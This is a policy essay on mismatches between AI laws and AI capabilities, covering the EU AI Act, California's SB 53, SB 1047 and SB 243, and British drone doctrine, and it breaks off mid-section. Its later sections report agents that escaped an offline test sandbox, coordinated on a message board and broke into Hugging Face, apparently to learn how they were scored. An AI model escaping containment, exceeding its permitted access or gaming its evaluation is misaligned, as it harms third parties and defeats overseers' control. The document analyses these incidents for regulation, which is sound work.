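# Why AI Rules Regulate Capabilities That Systems Lack and Miss Those They Have

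## How can a rule and a technology fail to match?

Regulators and courts apply laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for years after legislatures write them, while the systems keep changing. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that, and a law's wording can fail to match systems' capabilities in two ways. The law may assume a capability that the systems it covers lacked when legislators wrote it, called an imagined capability. Or it may fail to cover a capability that systems already had and that was already causing the kind of harm the law was about, called a missed capability.

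Two statutes come up often in this field: the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. Readers need to know a few technical terms to understand either one.

### Models, agents and compute

An AI model is a program that takes an input and produces a prediction, a classification or new content such as text. Most models today learn to do this from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with an interface, filters and other software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it.

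The line between an AI model and an AI system matters in law, but it is blurred. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. It discusses a 2023 case in which Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The order applied to the service, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the remedies did not reach.

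An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition delegating tasks to other agents and working with little or no human oversight. Developers make an agent by wrapping a model in software known as scaffolding, which can give the agent abilities that the model alone lacks.

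Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers or acts. For about a decade, most gains in ability came from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer on each problem.

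### The parts of a rule

In 1958, H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park, and legal philosophers have argued about it ever since. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply that the wording of a rule can never settle a case by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a Second World War truck that stands on a pedestal as a memorial. Later writers added an ambulance, a pushchair and a wheelchair, according to *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999). If the ban is meant to keep visitors safe, a purpose discussed in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020), it covers a moving car but not the memorial. Reasoning from purpose is also risky, however. In a version by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, a scooter rider decides that the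 sign applies only to dangerous vehicles, rides in, and is fined.

The sign is too short to show every place where a rule can go wrong, so suppose the council expands it into a by-law. Anyone who rides a vehicle with an engine above 50 cubic centimetres through the gate must fit the vehicle with a brake that works automatically when a child steps out. The by-law's purpose is to protect pedestrians. Its definition of a vehicle might be a wheeled machine that carries a person. Its trigger, the fact that makes it apply, is riding through the gate with an engine over the limit. The council uses engine size as a proxy for danger because engine size is easier to measure. The duty is to fit the brake.

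Each of these can fail while the others are sound. The council may have the danger wrong if it worries about motorcycles in a park where most injuries come from bicycles. The definition leaves out a delivery robot, which carries parcels and no person. A motorcycle hired inside the park doesn't set off the trigger, because it never passes the gate. The proxy doesn't work for an electric scooter, which has no cylinders no matter how fast it goes. And if no shop sells a brake that reacts to children, the duty requires a capability that doesn't exist.

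SB 53's purpose and its trigger can also fail to match. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the law's purpose is to make "catastrophic risk" more visible. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law therefore uses compute as a proxy for dangerous ability and revenue as a proxy for the resources to meet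 those duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The larger developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Legislature knew that its proxies were rough, and conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law.

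### Covering too much and too little

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not raise the concern behind it, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) finds both problems in definitions that describe AI as the ability to achieve goals. These definitions cover a program that plays games, which needs no regulation, but exclude a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. The car is excluded because it fails at its goal, even though that failure makes it dangerous.

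Narrowing a rule to exclude harmless systems tends to make it miss more harmful ones. Schuett recommends combining several elements to define what a rule covers, such as facial recognition systems that are used by police and built with supervised learning (a technique in which a model learns from labelled examples). Each added element excludes some harmless systems, but it can also exclude harmful ones. For example, this rule would not cover a police force that bought a facial recognition product built with a different technique.

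That third element makes the example a technology-specific rule, meaning its wording names or describes a particular technique or design. A technology-neutral rule is worded in terms of an effect, use or harm, whatever the technique. In the park, the limit on engine size is specific, and a ban on "anything likely to injure a person on foot" would be neutral. The AI Act became somewhat more technology-neutral during drafting. The 2021 proposal defined AI as software developed with techniques on an attached list. The adopted definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has no list and covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Lawyers disagree about how much neutral wording helps.

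The people who write definitions also picture the technology differently. In a 2019 study cited by Sun and colleagues, Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers define AI by technical function, while policymakers define it by comparison with human thinking and behaviour. Someone who drafts a rule with a person in mind may well assume that a machine has abilities that come naturally to people.

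### Five kinds of trigger

AI laws and proposals have used five main kinds of fact to decide whom a rule covers.

| Trigger | Provision | What makes it apply |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Draft EU AI Act (2021), Annex I | The developer built the software with a listed technique |
| Intended use | EU AI Act, Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use, such as employment or credit assessment |
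| Training compute | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Training took more than 10^25 FLOP |
| Tested capability | EU AI Act, Article 51(1)(a) | Evaluation shows "high impact capabilities" |
| Company size | California SB 53, "large frontier developer" | A frontier developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |

It is easy to check which technique a system uses, but the technique is a poor guide to how dangerous the system is. Any one technique on the 2021 list was enough to satisfy that part of the draft, so a recruiting tool that used simple statistics would have counted, as would one that used machine learning. Schuett objects that the two do not pose the same risks.

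Intended use comes closer to the harm, but the AI Act determines it from what the provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A product can therefore fall under the rule because its maker advertises an ability it lacks, while a product that has the ability is not covered if nobody offers it for that use. The Annex III duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

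The compute and capability rows of the table belong together because the EU's AI Act uses compute as a proxy for capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the "systemic risk" class, which carries extra duties, if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. The Commission describes this number, in its published answers on the Act, as a means of capturing the most advanced models.

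Rules use proxies for capability partly because of timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model only once it exists and can learn its effect on society only after release. A duty about how to handle training data therefore cannot depend on a test that comes months later. It also matters whether an outsider can check the figure. The report cites a New York AI law that let the regulated companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few complied.

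Company size is simple to verify, but Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of it as a trigger for AI rules. Small firms can build hugely influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a size threshold can also cover a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that have already met the compute test, which avoids the second problem but not the first. Bommasani and colleagues also discuss a trigger based on the number of people or businesses that use a model. The AI Act includes this number among the criteria that the Commission may weigh when it decides on its own to place a model in the systemic-risk class.

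### What "imagined" can mean

Critics of AI laws call quite different abilities "imagined," and the differences affect how serious a mistake it is to regulate them.

A rule can require an ability that no system has ever had and that no clear trend leads to. A statute that required chatbots never to state a falsehood would do this. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed producing text without false statements, at very high reliability, among the things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. The statute would require more than very high reliability, so a company could obey it only by withdrawing its chatbot, which may not be what the legislators wanted.

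Other abilities don't exist yet but are expected. Schuett's example is recursive self-improvement, which he suggests regulators might name in advance because it could lead to systems that surpass people at most mental work. No system had it in that strong sense when the paper appeared. But the proposed definition, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", is broader than this concern. Read literally, it also covers chess programs that get better by playing against themselves, which already existed. A rule about an expected ability can seem fanciful when it passes and ordinary a few years later, so any judgment of whether it fits the technology should specify a date.

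In a third group, the ability exists but in a different form from the one the rule describes. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of the face or body. A chatbot that works out from typed words that a customer is angry does something very similar, but on a plain reading the definition does not cover it, because the content of a message is not biometric data. Such drafting can produce both errors at once, if the ability the rule describes turns out not to work and the one in use goes unregulated.

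### When it makes sense to write a rule early

Writing a rule before an ability exists is not in itself a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers should not wait for observed harm and can also draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries.

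One way to address the mismatch is an if-then commitment, which sets out today what a company must do if a stated condition is met later. AI companies have adopted such commitments in their own safety frameworks, and these have been of some use. During 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. They did not first have to prove that the models had this ability. SB 53 uses the same idea by requiring large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and plan how they will respond to the test results. Until a model reaches a threshold, a rule of this kind requires little beyond testing.

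An early rule is a mistake if it applies before its condition is met, because companies then bear the full cost of guarding against something no system can do. It is also a mistake if it describes the future ability so specifically that it fails to cover the form that arrives, or if legislators pass it instead of a rule about harm that systems already cause. The first two faults are easier to forgive if the law can be corrected quickly. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only send recommendations to the Legislature, and the threshold stays at 10^26 until the Legislature changes it.

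## Which capabilities have AI rules wrongly assumed?

### Weapons that understand intent

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence wanted to separate automated aircraft from autonomous ones, because manufacturers used the two words interchangeably and the ministry thought the difference had moral and legal consequences. *JDN 2/11*, its doctrine note on drones, defines an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry added that such a system would in effect be self-aware and would need to understand a situation as well as a human does. It acknowledged that no drone in service or development met this standard. It expected companies to market complex future systems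 as autonomous, but told readers to keep calling them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

By then, machines could already navigate, land, and detect and recognise targets, all of which the note gives as examples of automated functions. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into enemy radars it detects. No person approves the particular target, but the Harpy is merely automated under the British definition.

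The ministry kept the definition in 2017, in *JDP 0-30.2*, the publication that replaced the note. The definition was doctrine, not law, but it mattered because the ministry tied it to its policy on autonomous weapons and its reading of international law. The policy was that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. The same paragraph says that such systems did not exist and might never do so. The campaign group Article 36 objected, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), that such a promise can sound progressive while leaving the government free to give its weapons more and more autonomy.

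Machine learning created another gap, because some systems that use it fit neither of the ministry's categories. A system that has learned to pick out vehicles in camera images doesn't follow written rules that people could use to predict what it will do, and it doesn't understand a commander's intent either.

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* records, and asked the government to bring it into line within eight months. The trade publication Army Technology reported that the United States, Norway and France based their definitions on how far a human is involved. Under that approach, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is autonomous whether or not it understands anything. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who gave evidence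 to the committee, told the publication that the ministry had adopted a sense of "autonomous" related to free will, whereas roboticists use the word for any robot that has sensors and is controlled by a computer program. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a later Lords inquiry that the broader definition would cover some existing weapons, while the British one seemed to cover only systems that might emerge in future.

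The ministry replied within weeks that it had no plans to change the wording and would keep working with a United Nations expert group that had not yet agreed on a definition (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2018). That November Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, complained that the group had ended each of its last three years by recommending another meeting, and predicted that the discussion would never end (*Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

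The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine. In December 2023, a second Lords committee proposed a replacement definition, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers declined to adopt this or any other definition. They argued that a definition based on what a system could do might cover weapons whose controls prevent them from acting autonomously, which is a reasonable worry. But they also said that campaigners would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems, a risk the old definition did not carry because no existing system met it.

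Britain has therefore had no official definition while its plans for AI in targeting advance. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in those plans. The 2011 definition has become less fanciful, because AI agents in 2026 can take a broad instruction in ordinary language and work out the steps themselves. This ability comes close to the definition's wording, though not to the self-awareness that the ministry read into it.

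### Robots as legal persons

The European Parliament's mistake, if it was one, did far less harm. In February 2017 it adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Members worried that if a robot made its own decisions, existing liability rules would not identify who should pay for the damage. They listed six options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The sixth was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

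Few robots in 2017 raised the problem. According to the resolution itself, car-parts suppliers and the electronics industry were driving the growth in robot sales. A worker injured by a factory robot can find its owner and manufacturer. Members partly acknowledged this by stating that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

The reply came in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote it, according to RENFORCE Blog (2018), and more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics backed it, according to Euronews (2018). They objected partly on technical grounds. In the passage that Gizmodo Australia quotes, they complained that the proposal overrated what the best robots could do, showed a superficial understanding of how machines learn, and took its picture of robots from science fiction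 and sensational press announcements. The resolution's first recital mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* notes that the proposal would, in practice, move liability from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

The rest of the letter did not depend on what robots could do, in 2018 or later. The signatories argued that a legal status modelled on that of a human being would give a robot rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights law.

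The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in a 2020 resolution on liability the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2024 the EU revised its Product Liability Directive so that, from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and its manufacturer is liable for defects. Electronic personhood never got beyond a list of options to study, so no company ever had to act on it. The British definition, by contrast, shaped government policy for years.

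### Hidden persuasion and readable faces

Two prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since 2 February 2025, concern capabilities that AI systems may not have. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

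When the European Commission proposed the ban on subliminal techniques in 2021, its example was an inaudible sound, tuned by AI to keep lorry drivers driving for longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found the example far-fetched. Psychologists have produced only modest subliminal effects in the laboratory. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, flashed the name of a soft drink at volunteers too briefly for them to notice it. The flashes made volunteers more likely to choose that drink only if they were already thirsty.

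Legislators fixed much of this before the Act passed. The 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques. The adopted text adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those built to do so. It can therefore cover a chatbot that deceives a lonely user into handing over their savings, which the draft would have missed because the chatbot uses no subliminal techniques.

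The ban on inferring emotions is harder to classify. Companies were selling products that claimed to read job applicants' or pupils' feelings from their faces, but that doesn't show that the products worked. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether facial movements reveal six common emotions, such as anger and fear. It examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel the emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. The link was weak in all three respects. Adults scowl only roughly 30% of the time when they are angry, though this is more often than chance would predict. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, so a camera can measure a scowl accurately without reliably identifying the emotion behind it.

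The EU AI Act's recitals, which set out the reasons for its provisions, suggest that legislators banned emotion-recognition products partly because they do not work. The ban therefore does not appear to assume that machines can read emotions. Recital 44 cites the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, close to the terms in which Barrett and colleagues framed their review. An employer who rejects applicants because of a meaningless score still harms them.

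Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about AI policy tend to assume a system does what its maker claims and move straight to the ethics of using it. They classify documented failures into types that include impossible tasks, engineering faults, breakdowns after release, and false claims about what a product can do. They want regulators to ask first whether a product works, and they point to consumer protection and product liability law as existing tools for this.

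The ban's limits make more sense, though, given the recital's other reason, which is that employees and pupils are in a weak position to refuse. If the only concern were that emotion recognition doesn't work, it would be odd for the Act to let police and border guards use it, subject to the duties for high-risk systems, since a face reveals no more at a border than in an office. It would also be odd to exempt medical and safety uses, where a wrong answer can be especially dangerous. The concern about refusal would remain even if the technology improved, and a system that really could read a worker's feelings might well be worse for the worker than an inaccurate one.

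### Duties that need a working detector or an alert person

The mistakes so far concern what a rule covers, but a rule can also require something that may not be possible. The Parliament's 2017 resolution, which is better known for the idea of electronic persons, would require that people can always reduce an AI system's computations to a form humans can understand. Nobody could do that for a large neural network in 2017.

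Laws on AI-generated content may seem to make the same kind of demand. California's Senate Bill 942, signed in September 2024, requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. The Legislature later postponed its start to 2 August 2026. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that they are artificial.

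Both duties are narrower than a demand to detect AI content in general. The Californian tool has to recognise only images, video and audio from the company's own system, which the company can make possible by hiding a signal in everything the system produces. Article 50 also covers text, but its marking methods have to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies can therefore comply, but the public may wrongly infer that a picture is not AI-generated because one company's detector finds no mark. The picture may come from another company's system, or from an open model whose user has switched the marking off. The mark may also have been removed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, destroyed many kinds of invisible mark by adding random noise to watermarked pictures and using another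 model to clean them up, which left the pictures looking much the same.

Detecting unmarked text is the more demanding problem, and the evidence on it has changed. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), derived a limit on how good any detector can be. Take one AI text and one human text at random, and let A be the chance that the detector rates the AI text as the more likely to be artificial. Let d be the total variation distance between AI and human writing, a measure of difference that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then

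A ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

If d is 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, this limit falls towards 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

The limit on detecting AI-generated text is correct but less discouraging than it looks. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argued that small differences add up over many samples or a long document, so a detector given enough text can do well unless human and AI writing are identical. Later evidence supports them. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested commercial detectors on text of many genres and lengths. The best detectors almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even when other software had rewritten the text to escape detection. On that evidence, assuming that reliable text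 detectors existed was wrong in 2023 but nearly right in 2025, at least for the models and evasion methods tested, though new models can change the answer again.

Human oversight has seen no comparable improvement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some forbid decisions made by a machine alone, some stress that an official may depart from the machine's advice, and others require that the official's involvement be meaningful. Green compared these expectations with research on how people behave when an algorithm advises them, and concluded that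 people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. They struggle to judge when the algorithm is wrong, defer to it when they shouldn't, and sometimes override it in ways that make decisions worse.

Here the human overseer lacks the capability that the rule assumes. Green also argues that such a policy can do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame for its errors. Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it puts a duty on the designer as well as the overseer, and that it names over-reliance as a danger, but naming the danger doesn't make anyone able to resist it. Green would require an agency to show that the proposed form of oversight works in practice before it adopts an algorithm. The same question applies to British weapons policy, since the government's 2024 response relies on "context-appropriate human involvement" instead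 of a definition.

### The risks that opponents called hypothetical

In 2024, critics said a California bill regulated imaginary abilities, but later events have made part of that criticism outdated. State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to take reasonable care against "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

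Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, an unusual step according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had written to Wiener that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

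Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not argue that the bill's risks were imaginary, and he rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe before acting. Ten days earlier he had signed the bill on detection tools.

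The two sides disagreed less about the models of 2024 than about the next few years. Lofgren's word "hypothetical" was a fair description of catastrophic harm at the time, and even the employees had written "soon". The first sign of who was right about cyberattacks came on 1 November 2024, when Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Defenders were using the agent, and they had the flaw fixed before it reached an official release. By November 2026 the evidence was much stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a paper by a team led by Scott Singer on how to implement California's later law, reports that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

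The claim that dangerous cyber abilities were too speculative to regulate proved wrong in about two years. The claim about catastrophe has held up better. The incidents Ziosi cites are intrusions that fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, although they make an attack on that scale easier to imagine. The evidence on biological weapons is more ambiguous, because developers added their 2025 safeguards only as a precaution. Lofgren's point about neglected harms was about priorities. It remains a good argument for laws on deepfakes and discrimination, but California could pass those as well, and it passed several on deepfakes that autumn. Newsom's objection about small models didn't depend on whether the dangerous ability existed, so the arrival of that ability doesn't affect it.

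SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, still focused on catastrophe and mainly required disclosure. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. It is uncertain whether that would have helped, because SB 1047 counted a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident only if the behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

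## Which real capabilities have AI rules missed?

### Models without a purpose

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which happened about six months after the law took effect. The EU's AI Act had a larger gap before it became law. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by the intended purpose their providers stated. It banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed heavy duties on a list of high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It required disclosure when people dealt with a chatbot or saw a deepfake, and placed almost no requirements on other uses.

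This scheme had no category for a model that could do many things, although such models already existed. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Given a few examples, the model could translate, answer questions and write short news stories that readers struggled to tell from human ones. OpenAI's paper on the model had also reported biases of gender, race and religion in its output. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had almost no obligations for GPT-3, because it did not intend the model for any listed use. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to examine the training data for bias, although it had never seen the data and could do little about the bias.

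The first proposal to address this gap would have written it into law. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body of national governments), suggested an article under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the seller under the Act. By 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the Council had changed its position. Its new text would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt those requirements. But the rules still depended on stated purpose, because a provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

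In June 2023 the European Parliament dropped purpose as the test for these models and proposed duties for the developer of a "foundation model" regardless of how it was later used. The developer would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check its data sources and document the model for companies that built on it. The final Act keeps this approach but has two levels of duties. Most providers of general-purpose models must write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, five years after GPT-3 appeared.

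The omission did little damage because the 2021 draft never became law. If the EU had passed it within a year, ChatGPT would have launched under an Act that required very little of OpenAI.

### Companion chatbots

People talk to companion chatbots for friendship, comfort or romance. Replika had offered one since 2017, so this capability was already familiar when the Commission drafted the Act. The main provision for chatbots, now in Article 50, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This protects people from being deceived, but someone who spends every evening with Replika generally knows that it is software and can still become dependent on it.

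Companion chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list either. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting a person's age or disability can apply to them, but a regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That is hard to show when the product's conversations differ for every user.

Regulators and private plaintiffs used general law against companion chatbots before AI rules addressed them. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots.

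California then passed a law for these products, Senate Bill 243, which was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must issue a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

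The Legislature had also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) noted that the bill carried penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and gave parents a right to sue. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might amount to a ban on minors using such tools. His warning was reasonable. The bill addressed a real capability that other rules had missed, but it required developers to guarantee that a large language model would never say a particular kind of thing, which no developer in 2025 could do.

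SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for tasks such as customer service, but its definition probably covers a general assistant like ChatGPT. This broad scope matters because people also confide in products that aren't sold as companions. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for releasing ChatGPT while allegedly knowing that it harmed users. The state based its claims on product liability, negligence and the law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. These claims don't require a court to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion.

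### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent clearly counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, whose definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The Act's definition of intended purpose is harder to apply to an agent. Suppose an employer subscribes to a general-purpose agent and tells it to fill a vacancy. The agent writes an advertisement, collects applications and ranks the candidates. Ranking candidates is a high-risk use, but the agent's provider sold it as an office assistant.

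Article 25 covers part of this by placing the provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who sets up the agent as a recruitment tool would therefore have to document a system that another company built, much like the start-up using GPT-3 in 2021, although the final Act at least requires the original provider to cooperate. If the employer asked only for the vacancy to be filled, and the agent chose to rank people as one step among many, it is hard to say who changed the purpose or when. The Act's drafters assumed that a person decides what a system is for before anyone uses it.

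Another problem is that when products from several companies cause harm in combination, the combination may have no provider, even though each product has one. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. One company may supply an agent's model, another the scaffolding and a third the tools, and the agent may hand work to agents from other companies.

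The Act's rules for models come closer to covering agents. Annex XIII lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use among the criteria for classifying it as a systemic risk, so the Commission can consider an agent's abilities when it classifies the underlying model. This reaches the largest developers but does less about a modest model that a small company has made much more capable with good scaffolding.

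### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model. Staff turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in OpenAI's public products and confined the agents to an environment with no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

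No one appears to have told the agents to do this. Pho reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board where they could communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported soon afterwards that it was unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, whereas early accounts had said they were stealing the answers to their test.

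Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

### Why California's law did not apply

The compute threshold was probably not the obstacle. SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations and counts later refinement of a model toward that total. Outsiders cannot check the figure because OpenAI does not usually publish training compute. But Arnold and Llerena treat both models as frontier models, and Snow's statement concerned the hack, not the models' size.

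The attack happened during internal testing, but that did not put it outside the law either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, 2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting laws include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That is a sensible general recommendation, but a gap in such coverage does not explain this case. SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not depend on release, and the reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with a model's internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

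The obstacle was the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches. One mentions weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and another mentions loss of control.

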